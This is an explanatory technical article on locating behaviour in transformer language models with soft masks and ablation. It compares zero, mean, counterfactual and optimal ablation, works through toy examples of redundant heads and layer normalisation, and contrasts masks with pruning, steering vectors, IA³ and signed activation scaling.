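# Soft masks over neural network components: locating behaviour with learned scaling factors, and how this differs from pruning

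## Ablation and the question of where a behaviour is computed

A soft mask is a set of trainable numbers, called gates, that each scale the output of one component of a neural network. A component is any part of the network that one can scale or remove on its own. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent, the method used to train them originally, adjusts the gates in small steps until their pattern indicates which components matter for some behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a trained network computes and how, use soft masks for localisation, which means finding the components that a behaviour depends on. Engineers use almost the same gates for pruning, where they permanently remove parts of a network to make it smaller or faster.

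Ablation is the more direct way to localise a behaviour. Researchers remove a component and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. Soft masks are a graded version of the same experiment and share most of its difficulties.

### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, a tiny one that OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test subject for this kind of work. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a long vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each of the 12 layers reads from this vector and adds to it without overwriting anything, so its final value is the sum of the initial encoding and everything the layers' components added.

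Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at each position and compares it with key vectors at that position and the earlier ones. It then takes a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to 1. An output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The heads in a layer run in parallel.

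The other half of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies a fixed direction $w_j$ in the residual stream by an activation $a_j(x)$, a single number that depends on the input. The MLP outputs the sum of these products, $\sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$.

Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each read. This complicates ablation, because removing one component changes the length of the stream vector and therefore the weight of every other contribution at the next read. After the last layer and a final normalisation, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

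### Hard ablation and its reference values

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) supplied the example that much of the later literature uses. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the indirect object. They measured GPT-2 small's performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The difference stays the same when both logits rise or fall equally, which keeps general grammar out of the result but also hides any damage that affects both names equally.

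Hard ablation removes a component entirely by replacing its output with a reference value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The simplest reference value is zero, but zero is an arbitrary choice. Later components may depend on a component's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing the output removes both that offset and the information the component carries. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

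They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that this deletes information that varies across the set and preserves information that is constant across it. For a head that copies a name to the end of the sentence, the average preserves the information that a name is due, but not which name. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the experiment removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary indirect-object sentences, where one name always repeats, would have preserved the repetition signal.

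The remaining common replacement value is the component's value on a counterfactual input, a matched sentence such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The head then passes on real information about the wrong sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish this from resample ablation, which takes the value from a randomly drawn input.

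The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on the same five heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the degradation was 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between random subsamples of the problems. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it covers only one set of five heads, and those heads were so influential that removing them by almost any method would have had a visible effect.

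### Why removing components one at a time can mislead

Consider a toy model with two heads that do the same job. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be their gates, each 1 if the head is in place and 0 if it is gone, and let the strength of the behaviour be

$$\min(m_1+m_2,\;1).$$

With both heads in place, the output is min(2, 1) = 1. Removing either head gives min(1, 1), which is still 1, and removing both gives 0. Someone who tests the heads separately measures two effects of zero and concludes that neither head contributes to the behaviour, although together they produce all of it. If the output were the product $m_1m_2$, separate tests would instead overstate the heads' combined effect, because removing either one would destroy the behaviour and the two effects would add up to twice the original output.

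Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the problem to the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. This assumption often fails in transformers. When Wang and colleagues removed all the "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent because other heads, the "backup name movers", made up for the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score that measures components one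 at a time in the intact model.

Ablation can miss a main name mover almost as easily as it misses the backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) in two directions. Replacing its output with a counterfactual value in an otherwise normal run lowered the logit difference by 0.29, ranking it twelfth of 144 heads. Restoring its normal output in an otherwise counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, used mean ablation and likewise found that head 9.9 had almost no effect on its own but was important in pairs.

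The real heads behave less neatly than the toy model, because two heads can share a function without substituting for each other. Four of the eight documented backups closely resemble name movers, but for three of those four, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Compensation was clearer in heads such as 10.2, whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

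The effect of intervening on two components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the size of this difference varies greatly with the component. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei et al., 2026) measured it in GPT-2 small by swapping in counterfactual values for two components at once, then subtracting their separate effects from the joint effect. The metric was the relative change in a ratio of probabilities that expresses gender bias. For pairs of attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, the difference stayed within about 0.005 of zero, compared with an effect of 0.105 for the most influential single head in the model. For pairs of whole MLP layers, tested on a different set of sentences, it ranged from about −37 to +11.

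The MLP figures need some care. Effects that add in the logits multiply in ratios of probabilities, so two layers whose effects on the logits added up exactly would still show a discrepancy on this metric. Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide a cleaner case because they measured the logit difference itself. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads as the circuit for the task, meaning a subset of components that reproduces the behaviour when the rest are ablated. Ablating those 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number describes what the other 118 heads contribute, because removing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was in place and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had been ablated.

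There are too many combinations of components to test them all. A model with n components has $2^n$ subsets, which is about $2\times10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Even groups of exactly five heads number about 481 million. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets at random and also searched greedily, and the greedy search found gaps in their circuit that random sampling had missed.

### What a single-head ablation can establish

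Redundancy makes ablation miss components that matter. Ablation can also flag components that do not matter, or remove something other than what the experimenter intended. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026), Huang examined these errors in single-head zero ablation on GPT-2 small. In the copying task, each prompt contained four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, chose the five most influential heads on one half and evaluated them on the other.

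Huang found that an existing implementation of head ablation did not remove individual heads. A layer's attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by the output matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice before this multiplication removes that head. The implementation instead zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, which removes some channels of the mixture and leaves every head partly in place. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the top five heads shared no heads.

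The choice of metric can also hide damage. GPT-2 small scored 99.5 per cent on copying and 0 per cent on simple additions, the comparison task. Its accuracy on the additions could not fall any further, and on copying a head could lose much of its influence without changing which word the model ranked first. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both cases.

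On that scale, removing one of the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the held-out half, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and no set in either group reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

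It is much less certain that these heads matter specifically for copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage could easily spread to all later layers. Ablating the selected heads hurt copying more than addition by 0.139 nats, but random sets of heads matched or beat that margin often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, the margin shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads selected in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001), so the weak result may be particular to GPT-2 small.

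Matched controls of this kind protect against false positives, but they do not help detect redundant heads. Huang selected heads by removing them one at a time, which would have missed a pair like the one in the toy model. The study also used zero as its only reference value, so it is unclear how much of the measured damage comes from feeding the network activations that did not occur in training.

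### From a switch to a dial

A hard ablation has two settings. Nothing forces that restriction. If $o(x)$ is a component's output and $r$ the reference value, the network can run just as well on

$$m\,o(x)+(1-m)\,r,$$

where the gate $m$ is 1 for an untouched component, 0 for an ablated one, and anything in between for a partial removal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that ordinary ablations are already settings on such a dial, but ones the experimenter hasn't chosen. They paired true statements with false counterparts and placed each intervention on a neuron on a scale where +1 is the normal activation and −1 is the activation on the counterpart. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero then puts it at −2, well past its value on the false statement. For another pair of statements, zero falls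 at a different point on the scale.

When they varied the scaling factor between +1 and −1, the contributions of later components mostly changed linearly. Across four models, 68 of 81 tested directions had a slope reliably different from zero. Most of the 68 opposed the neuron under study before any intervention, and their opposition shrank in proportion as its signal weakened. On this account, what looks like backups activating is existing opposition weakening. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, and the two accounts may fit different heads. The evidence for linearity comes mainly from one true-or-false task, with a smaller check on the indirect-object heads of GPT-2 small.

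The main advantage of continuous gates for localisation is that they allow the use of gradients. A single backward pass, the calculation used in ordinary training, shows how the logit difference would respond to a small change in each gate. Gradient descent can then adjust all 144 gates together, without listing subsets. However, the gradient only describes the effect of small changes. In the toy model, the output stays at 1 until the two gates sum to less than 1, so slightly lowering either gate from its full setting has no effect. Where training leaves those two gates therefore depends on the other terms in the objective.

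## What a soft mask is and how it is trained

A soft mask applies the gate formula from the previous section to many components at once. With $h$ for a component's output and $r$ for its reference value, each component passes on

$$\tilde h = m\,h+(1-m)\,r$$

to the rest of the network, and hard ablation is the case $m=0$. The gate moves the output along the straight line from $r$ to $h$. If $h=(4,1)$ and $r=(2,1)$, a gate of 0.25 gives $(2.5,1)$. The second coordinate stays put because $h$ and $r$ agree on it, so the gate cannot affect anything the component has in common with its reference value.

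*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls this a soft interchange intervention and takes the reference value $r$ from an ordinary run on a counterfactual input. The component computes $h$ in the masked run, from a residual stream that earlier gates have altered. A gate of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a component produces its normal output. For example, if gates in layer 3 change the input to a head in layer 9, the head's output will be unusual even if its own gate is fully open.

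### What the gates scale, and how far

To keep a gate between 0 and 1, researchers usually train an unrestricted number $s$ and set $m=\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the sigmoid function. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a search for attention heads that a task doesn't need, every $s$ starts at 5. This sets each gate to about 0.99, so training begins close to the full model. For a simple baseline mask, Arora and colleagues divide $s$ by a temperature that falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. If $s$ stays at 1, the gate rises from 0.505 to 0.99995, going from soft to nearly hard as the temperature falls.

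Other masks have no bounds. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply each component's output by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ can be any real number. This is the general formula with $m=1+\alpha$ and zero as the reference value. At $\alpha=0$ the output is unchanged, and positive values amplify it. At $\alpha=-1$ the output is removed, and below $-1$ its sign is reversed.

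Which unit to scale is a separate choice. In GPT-2 small, scaling each attention head takes 144 gates, and scaling each MLP neuron takes 36,864. Stoehr and colleagues also give each token position its own gate. If one output per layer is scaled, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL has 912 gates for a 19-token prompt. These gates show where in the sentence a component matters, but they only fit prompts of the same length, and ideally of the same structure.

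Soft masks can also work at a finer level than whole heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate directions, and gives each direction inside a head or MLP its own gate between 0 and 1. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson gate connections instead, so a head can reach one later component at full strength and another not at all. Arora and colleagues apply the same formula to weights. Each of their gates blends a group of weights' values from two versions of a model, for example before and after training to follow instructions. Finer gates can separate functions that share a head, but they require fitting many more numbers on the same data.

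### Choosing a reference value by training it

A soft mask inherits the arbitrariness of the reference value from hard ablation. Li and Janson's solution is to train that value too. They look for the best performance the model could still reach without any information from the component, and replace its output with the constant that achieves it:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal L\big(M(x;\,h\to a),\,M(x)\big)$$

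Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on input $x$, and $M(x;\,h\to a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal L$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This method is called optimal ablation.

Their argument distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also supply false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a model may rely on one component to distinguish two inputs with different labels. Without that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, no more information is lost, but the model gives the wrong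 label a probability of one and the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation provably does the least harm of any method whose replacement values do not depend on the input, a group that includes zero, mean and resample ablation. The expected loss of any such method is an average of the losses from particular constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because a matched sentence shares most of its words with the original and its activations still carry information about them.

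Li and Janson tested the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one component at a time, with the indirect-object task.

| Reference value | Average damage (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

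For the median component, optimal ablation did a third as much damage as mean ablation and a ninth as much as zero ablation. It did 89 per cent as much damage as counterfactual ablation, so the large gap between the two methods' averages must come from a minority of components. Optimal ablation also did better on whole circuits. With 1,000 connections kept and the rest ablated, the best circuits had 32 per cent less loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 62 per cent less than under mean ablation.

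The mean would be the best constant if everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error. Neither condition holds in a transformer, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. The best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated, so methods that test one removal after another would need separate constants for each candidate circuit. Trainable gates avoid this problem because the same gradient descent can adjust the gates and the constants together.

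A trained constant could also make the network solve the task with a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks because, they argue, dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers found in the same model on the same task are a reason to be less confident.

### The gradient of a gate

The masked output can also be written as $r+m(h-r)$. Raising $m$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves the output by $\varepsilon(h-r)$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked output, meaning the list of how strongly the loss responds to each coordinate, then

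$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial m}=g\cdot(h-r).$$

If $h-r=(2,0)$ and $g=(-0.3,\,5)$, the dot product is −0.6, so opening the gate by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.006. The loss is far more sensitive to the second coordinate, but this has no effect because the component's output matches the reference value there.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, derived the version with $r=0$ and used it to decide which heads to prune first. They found it crucial to take the absolute value for each example before averaging, because otherwise large positive and negative effects cancelled out. Ordinary gate training averages signed gradients, so a head that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half gives its gate an average gradient of zero, however much it matters on each prompt.

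When all gates are at 1, $g\cdot(h-r)$ estimates the effect of a full ablation by extending the slope at $m=1$ to $m=0$. Arora and colleagues trace this score to a 2017 method that multiplies activations by gradients, which interpretability researchers later reinvented as attribution patching. In the earlier toy model, where the behaviour has strength $\min(m_1+m_2,\,1)$, the score is zero for both heads.

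Training recomputes the score at every step, using the current values of the other gates. Suppose the first gate has fallen to 0.6 and the second to 0.3. The behaviour now has strength 0.9, and the slope for each gate has changed from 0 to 1. In a real network, both factors in the dot product change, because the gradient passes back through a partly masked network and $h$ is computed from altered inputs. This recomputation is the advantage of a trained mask over a single attribution score. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of their own method corresponds, on average, to a weighted form of integrated gradients, an older technique that averages gradients along a path.

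Because each gate $m$ is the sigmoid of $s$, the gradient with respect to $s$ is the gate's gradient times $m(1-m)$. This factor is 0.25 for a gate at 0.5 but only 0.0066 for one that starts at $s=5$. Under plain gradient descent, gates near 0 or 1 therefore hardly move, even if moving them would reduce the loss. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, largely compensates by dividing each gradient by its recent size. It can overcompensate, because on the first step $s$ may change as much for a component with a tiny effect as for one with a large effect.

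All this assumes that the weights stay frozen. If they train along with the gates, the network can adapt to almost any mask. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) gives a related example, using gates inside the attention calculation of a model with 31 million weights. A model trained together with learned gates reached a perplexity of 48.73 (lower means better text prediction), and one trained with random, fixed gates reached 49.83, so learning where to put the gates helped very little. When the attention weights were frozen, training the same kind of gates for 500 steps lowered perplexity from 46.86 to 37.33, about the level of a model with no gates (37.32). These gates were meant to make attention sparse rather than to localise a behaviour, but the same problem affects localisation, because a gate pattern that the network has adapted to is weak evidence of how the network worked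 beforehand.

### The training objective and the resting value

Left to the task alone, gradient descent would adjust every gate that had any effect on the loss. The objective therefore includes a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i|m_i-m_{\text{rest}}|$$

The sum of absolute differences is called an L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The resting value, $m_{\text{rest}}$, is where a gate ends up if its component makes no difference to the task.

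The L1 penalty replaces the ideal penalty, a count of the gates that have left their resting value. Gradient descent can't minimise a count, because it is flat except where it jumps, but the L1 penalty has a constant slope. With $\lambda=0.1$, a gate leaves its resting value only if moving it lowers the task loss by more than 0.1 per unit of movement. A squared penalty would not produce a sparse mask, because its slope shrinks to zero near the resting value, so every gate with even a slight effect on the loss would move a little. Even with L1, gradient descent rarely leaves a gate exactly at its resting value, so Stoehr and colleagues treat changes of less than 0.01 as negligible.

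The size of the mask depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Stoehr and colleagues report that the number of training steps and the noise in the starting values also strongly affect the result. If ten gates survive, we can conclude only that moving them improved the task loss enough to outweigh the penalty at that $\lambda$, not that the behaviour involves ten components.

The resting value affects how to interpret the gates that move away from it. If the gates rest at $m_{\text{rest}}=1$ (untouched) and the task loss rewards a change in the behaviour, most of the network runs as usual, and the gates that have moved mark places where a change is enough to alter the behaviour. If the gates rest at $m_{\text{rest}}=0$ (removed) and the task loss rewards keeping the behaviour, most of the network is removed, and the gates that remain open mark a set of components that is enough to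 preserve the behaviour.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model uses the same components for a fact, such as the official language of a country, when the question comes in different formats. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a mask over heads and neurons, with an L1 penalty on $1-m$ that pushed the gates towards 1, the value that leaves a component unchanged. Each gate was either 0 or 1 in the forward pass, and the sigmoid was used only to compute gradients. One term in the loss pushed the probability of the right answer down to chance level when the selected components were zeroed. Other terms protected the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format. In OLMo-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, removing the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent and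 changed the protected cases by at most 8 per cent.

Their loss also included a test of sufficiency. They replaced the country's name with meaningless placeholder tokens, then restored the normal activations of only the selected components. This recovered between 69 and 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. The rest of the network was still running and the rest of the question was still in place, so the test shows only that the components were enough to supply the missing fact. That is a much weaker result than answering the question with everything else removed.

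*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* uses an objective that pushes heads towards removal as long as the model's loss on ordinary text stays within a permitted margin. The gates still start at 0.99, so a gate's starting value does not show which value the objective pushes it towards.

When a mask is meant to preserve a behaviour, the task loss defines that behaviour by comparing the masked model's predictions with either the correct answers or the full model's predictions. Li and Janson prefer the full model's predictions. If the correct answers were the target, a mask could outperform the full model on the task by closing the gates of components that hurt its performance, even though those components are part of how the model behaves.

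### Training a mask on the toy model

The two-headed toy model shows how much the resting value matters. To preserve the behaviour with gates that rest at "removed" and $\lambda=0.1$, training minimises

$$1-\min(m_1+m_2,\;1)+0.1\,(m_1+m_2).$$

With both gates at 1, the behaviour is intact and the loss is 0.2, all of which comes from the penalty. Lowering the gates reduces the penalty without weakening the behaviour until their sum reaches 1. Below that, the behaviour weakens ten times as fast as the penalty falls, so training stops at a sum of 1, where the loss is 0.1. All splits with that sum have the same loss, so (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) are all optimal.

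The final gate values depend on where the gates start. The penalty lowers both gates equally, so a start at (1, 1) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and a start at (0.9, 0.6) ends at (0.65, 0.35). Someone who read 0.65 and 0.35 as importance scores would conclude that the first head matters almost twice as much as the second, but the heads are identical and their gates differ only because they started at different values.

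A hard mask can't set both gates to 0.5. Its best options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a loss of 0.1, and the choice between them is arbitrary because nothing in the model distinguishes the two heads. Rounding the soft mask doesn't help either, since any threshold either keeps both heads when only one is needed or removes both and destroys the behaviour. The problem arises because the L1 penalty is the same for (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), whereas a count of nonzero gates would be two for the first and one for the second. To keep gates from getting stuck at intermediate values, some methods sample them from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, such as the hard concrete distribution.

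Now let the gates rest at "untouched", and let the aim be to abolish the behaviour:

$$\min(m_1+m_2,\;1)+0.1\,(2-m_1-m_2)$$

Closing both gates gives the lowest loss, 0.2, compared with 1 for leaving them open. Gradient descent from (1, 1) does not reach this solution, because lowering either gate a little adds to the penalty without weakening the behaviour, so both gates stay at 1. From any start where the gates sum to less than 1, such as (0.4, 0.4), training goes straight to (0, 0).

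The two objectives produce different masks for the same pair of heads. A mask trained to preserve the behaviour keeps gate values that add up to one head, because that is enough. A mask trained to abolish the behaviour marks both heads, because removing less would leave it intact, or marks neither if training starts from the full model. A trained mask can therefore miss redundant components, just as single ablations can. Real heads are never exact copies, so small differences would determine which head the mask favours, but the mask may then make a slight advantage look like a difference in kind.

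### Why a gate of 0.5 does not mean half as important

Layer normalisation is another reason not to interpret gates as shares of importance. In a simplified form, it divides the residual stream by its length. If one component contributes $a=(12,0)$ and another contributes $b=(0,5)$, the stream is $(12,5)$, which has length 13, and the next layer receives $(0.92,\,0.38)$.

If both components have a gate of 0.5 and a reference value of zero, the stream is $(6,2.5)$. Its length is 6.5, and the next layer receives the same $(0.92,\,0.38)$ as before. If only $a$ has a gate of 0.5, the stream is $(6,5)$, with length 7.81, and the next layer receives $(0.77,\,0.64)$. Halving the gate on $a$ therefore reduces its contribution by only 17 per cent and raises the contribution of $b$ by 66 per cent, although the gate on $b$ is unchanged.

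The first case extends to the whole network. Suppose every component and the initial encoding of the tokens each have a gate of 0.5, with zero as the reference value. Every layer then receives a stream half as long as usual and normalises it back to its usual size, so every component computes its usual output and adds half of it. The final normalisation cancels the factor of one half, so the model's predictions are unchanged, apart from a slight difference because actual models add a tiny constant inside the normalisation. Reading the gate values literally would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that every component had lost half its influence.

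In practice the initial encoding seldom has a gate, so the symmetry is not exact. The effect of a gate still depends on how large the component's contribution is compared with everything else in the stream. Two heads can both have a gate value of 0.5 even though one has lost most of its effect and the other hardly any.

### How soft masks differ from steering vectors and fine-tuning

A steering vector alters a component's output by adding a trained vector $v$ to $h$, whereas a soft mask with a zero reference value multiplies $h$ by a number. Stoehr and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 XL. For the 19-token prompt, the mask had 912 trainable numbers and the steering vectors had 1,459,200, because each location needed a vector with 1,600 entries. When they fitted the vectors five times on the same prompt, the directions differed each time, but the lengths varied less.

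Using a single number per component helps with localisation because scaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component already writes, but can't make a component contribute if its output is zero. A steering vector can insert useful information at a location where the model had none. Its success there shows that later layers can use a signal from that location, but they may never receive one in normal operation.

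The arithmetic of scaling does not by itself make a method a tool for localisation. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, introduced IA³, which also trains multipliers on a frozen transformer. It learns three vectors per layer. One scales the MLP's neurons, another the coordinates of the value vectors, and the remaining one the coordinates of the keys:

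$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k\odot K^\top)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v\odot V),\qquad \big(l_{\text{ff}}\odot\gamma(W_1x)\big)W_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, $\gamma$ is the MLP's nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are its weight matrices. All entries of the learned vectors start at 1, so the model is initially unchanged. The vector $l_{\text{ff}}$ is a set of neuron gates with zero as the reference value. The key vector $l_k$ changes which tokens the head attends to, which a gate on the head's output cannot do.

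IA³ was designed to make a model better at a new task using a few dozen labelled examples. In a comparison with nine similar methods on T0-3B, a language model with three billion weights, only IA³ beat training all the weights. After training, the multipliers can be absorbed into the weight matrices, so running the model takes no extra computation. *RoSA* (2024) found IA³ clearly weaker than methods with more trainable numbers on three larger datasets, including GSM8K, though still competitive when examples were few. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of this kind, still includes it.

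IA³ has no sparsity penalty, so nothing keeps its multipliers at 1 where they make little difference, and a map of them would not clearly separate the important places from the rest. Its loss also rewards correct answers on the new task, whether or not the model could already give them, so a large multiplier shows where an adjustment helped the model improve. To locate an existing behaviour, the objective has to be defined in terms of that behaviour and penalise every change to a gate.

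## Signed scaling factors as a map of locations

Stoehr and colleagues designed activation scaling around an objective of this kind. They contrast it with pruning and describe their trained scalars as a soft mask that gives "an interpretable map of locations". A location is the output of an attention block or an MLP, or the residual stream itself, at one layer and one token position.

### Flipping an answer in both directions

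The intervention adds an overall strength $\beta$ to the multiplier $1+\alpha$ from the previous section:

$$\tilde h=(1+\beta\alpha)\,h.$$

Training sets each $\alpha$, while the experimenter sets $\beta$, a single number for the whole model. At $\beta=0$ the model runs as usual, and changing the sign of $\beta$ reverses the intervention. With $\alpha=0.3$, a component's output grows by 30 per cent at $\beta=1$ and shrinks by 30 per cent at $\beta=-1$.

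Each training example has a prompt, a right answer and a wrong answer. The two tasks are the indirect-object task and country-capital conflicts. The second puts a false statement in the prompt, as in "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The right answer is "Berlin", which the model learned in training, and the wrong one is "Paris", which the prompt supplies.

Let $d(\beta)$ be the logit difference, right answer minus wrong answer, at strength $\beta$. The main term of the loss is

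$$\max\big(0,\;\mu-d(1)\big)+\max\big(0,\;\mu+d(-1)\big).$$

The loss reaches zero when the right answer leads by at least the margin $\mu$ at $\beta=1$ and the wrong answer leads by at least $\mu$ at $\beta=-1$. If the margin is 1 and the model starts with a logit difference of 3.56, GPT-2 small's average on the indirect-object task, the first half of the loss is already zero and the second half is 4.56. Training therefore starts by pushing the model toward the wrong answer on prompts it gets right, and toward the right answer on prompts where it repeats the false capital.

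Stoehr and colleagues call the second term faithfulness. Circuit researchers usually use that word for how closely a model reduced to selected components reproduces the full model's behaviour. Here it means leaving unrelated tokens alone, and it is measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the scalars, at both signs of $\beta$. The formula is stricter than that description because it also includes the two answer tokens. If a model assigns "Berlin" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, swapping the two and changing nothing else gives a KL divergence of 0.21 nats. Part of the trade-off between flipping the answer and staying faithful therefore comes from the formula.

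The last term is an L1 penalty on the scalars, which rest at $\alpha=0$.

### What the sign adds

Suppose three components contribute 3, −2 and 0.1 to the logit difference, and their effects add up to 1.1. With gates between 0 and 1, closing the first component's gate lowers the difference to −1.9, and closing the second's raises it to 3.1. Finding both effects takes two separate masks. A mask trained to promote the right answer would leave the first gate at 1, as it would for a component that does nothing.

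Signed scalars put both kinds of component on one map, with positive scalars for components whose output favours the right answer and negative scalars for those whose output favours the wrong answer. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ on the first component gives a difference of 2.6 at $\beta=1$ and −0.4 at $\beta=-1$. Setting $\alpha=-0.6$ on the second gives differences of 2.3 and −0.1 at the same values of $\beta$.

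At $\beta=1$, a scalar of −0.6 only weakens a component's output, while a scalar below −1 reverses it. Reversal matters when no component raises the wrong answer's score relative to the right answer's. If two components contribute 2 and 1 to the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores, gates between 0 and 1 can't bring that difference below 0, but multiplying the first component's output by −1 brings it to −1.

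The L1 penalty makes zeros harder to interpret than signs. In the example with three components, flipping the answer with a margin of 1 requires shifting the logit difference by 2.1 in each direction. The L1 penalty is smallest when $\alpha=0.7$ on the first component and 0 on the others, because the second would need $\alpha=-1.05$ to produce the same shift. The second component then looks irrelevant although it contributes −2. This happens even without redundancy or interaction between components.

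*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) tested full reversal in a larger model, Mistral-7B. It ranked the model's heads by how well words for a concept, such as country names, could account for their outputs, then multiplied the top heads by −1. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 per cent of the total, clearly reduced the model's score on trivia questions whose answer was a country, while its score on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers had little effect. However, reversal changes the output twice as much as removal does, so the result combines the loss of the heads' information with the effect of adding its opposite. The factor of −1 was also set by hand rather than learned, as is the factor in *From Concepts to Components* (2025), a single number that strengthens or weakens a whole group of heads.

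*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues more generally against restricting masks to values between 0 and 1, because this favours parts of a network that line up with individual neurons or weights, and there is no particular reason for training to organise a network that way. Its method splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, and each part amounts to a mask over the weights. A weight of 1 might be the sum of 3 from one part and −2 from another, which correspond to mask values of 3 and −2. Activation scaling also allows values outside the 0-to-1 range, but it still uses predefined locations.

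### Scaling the whole residual stream

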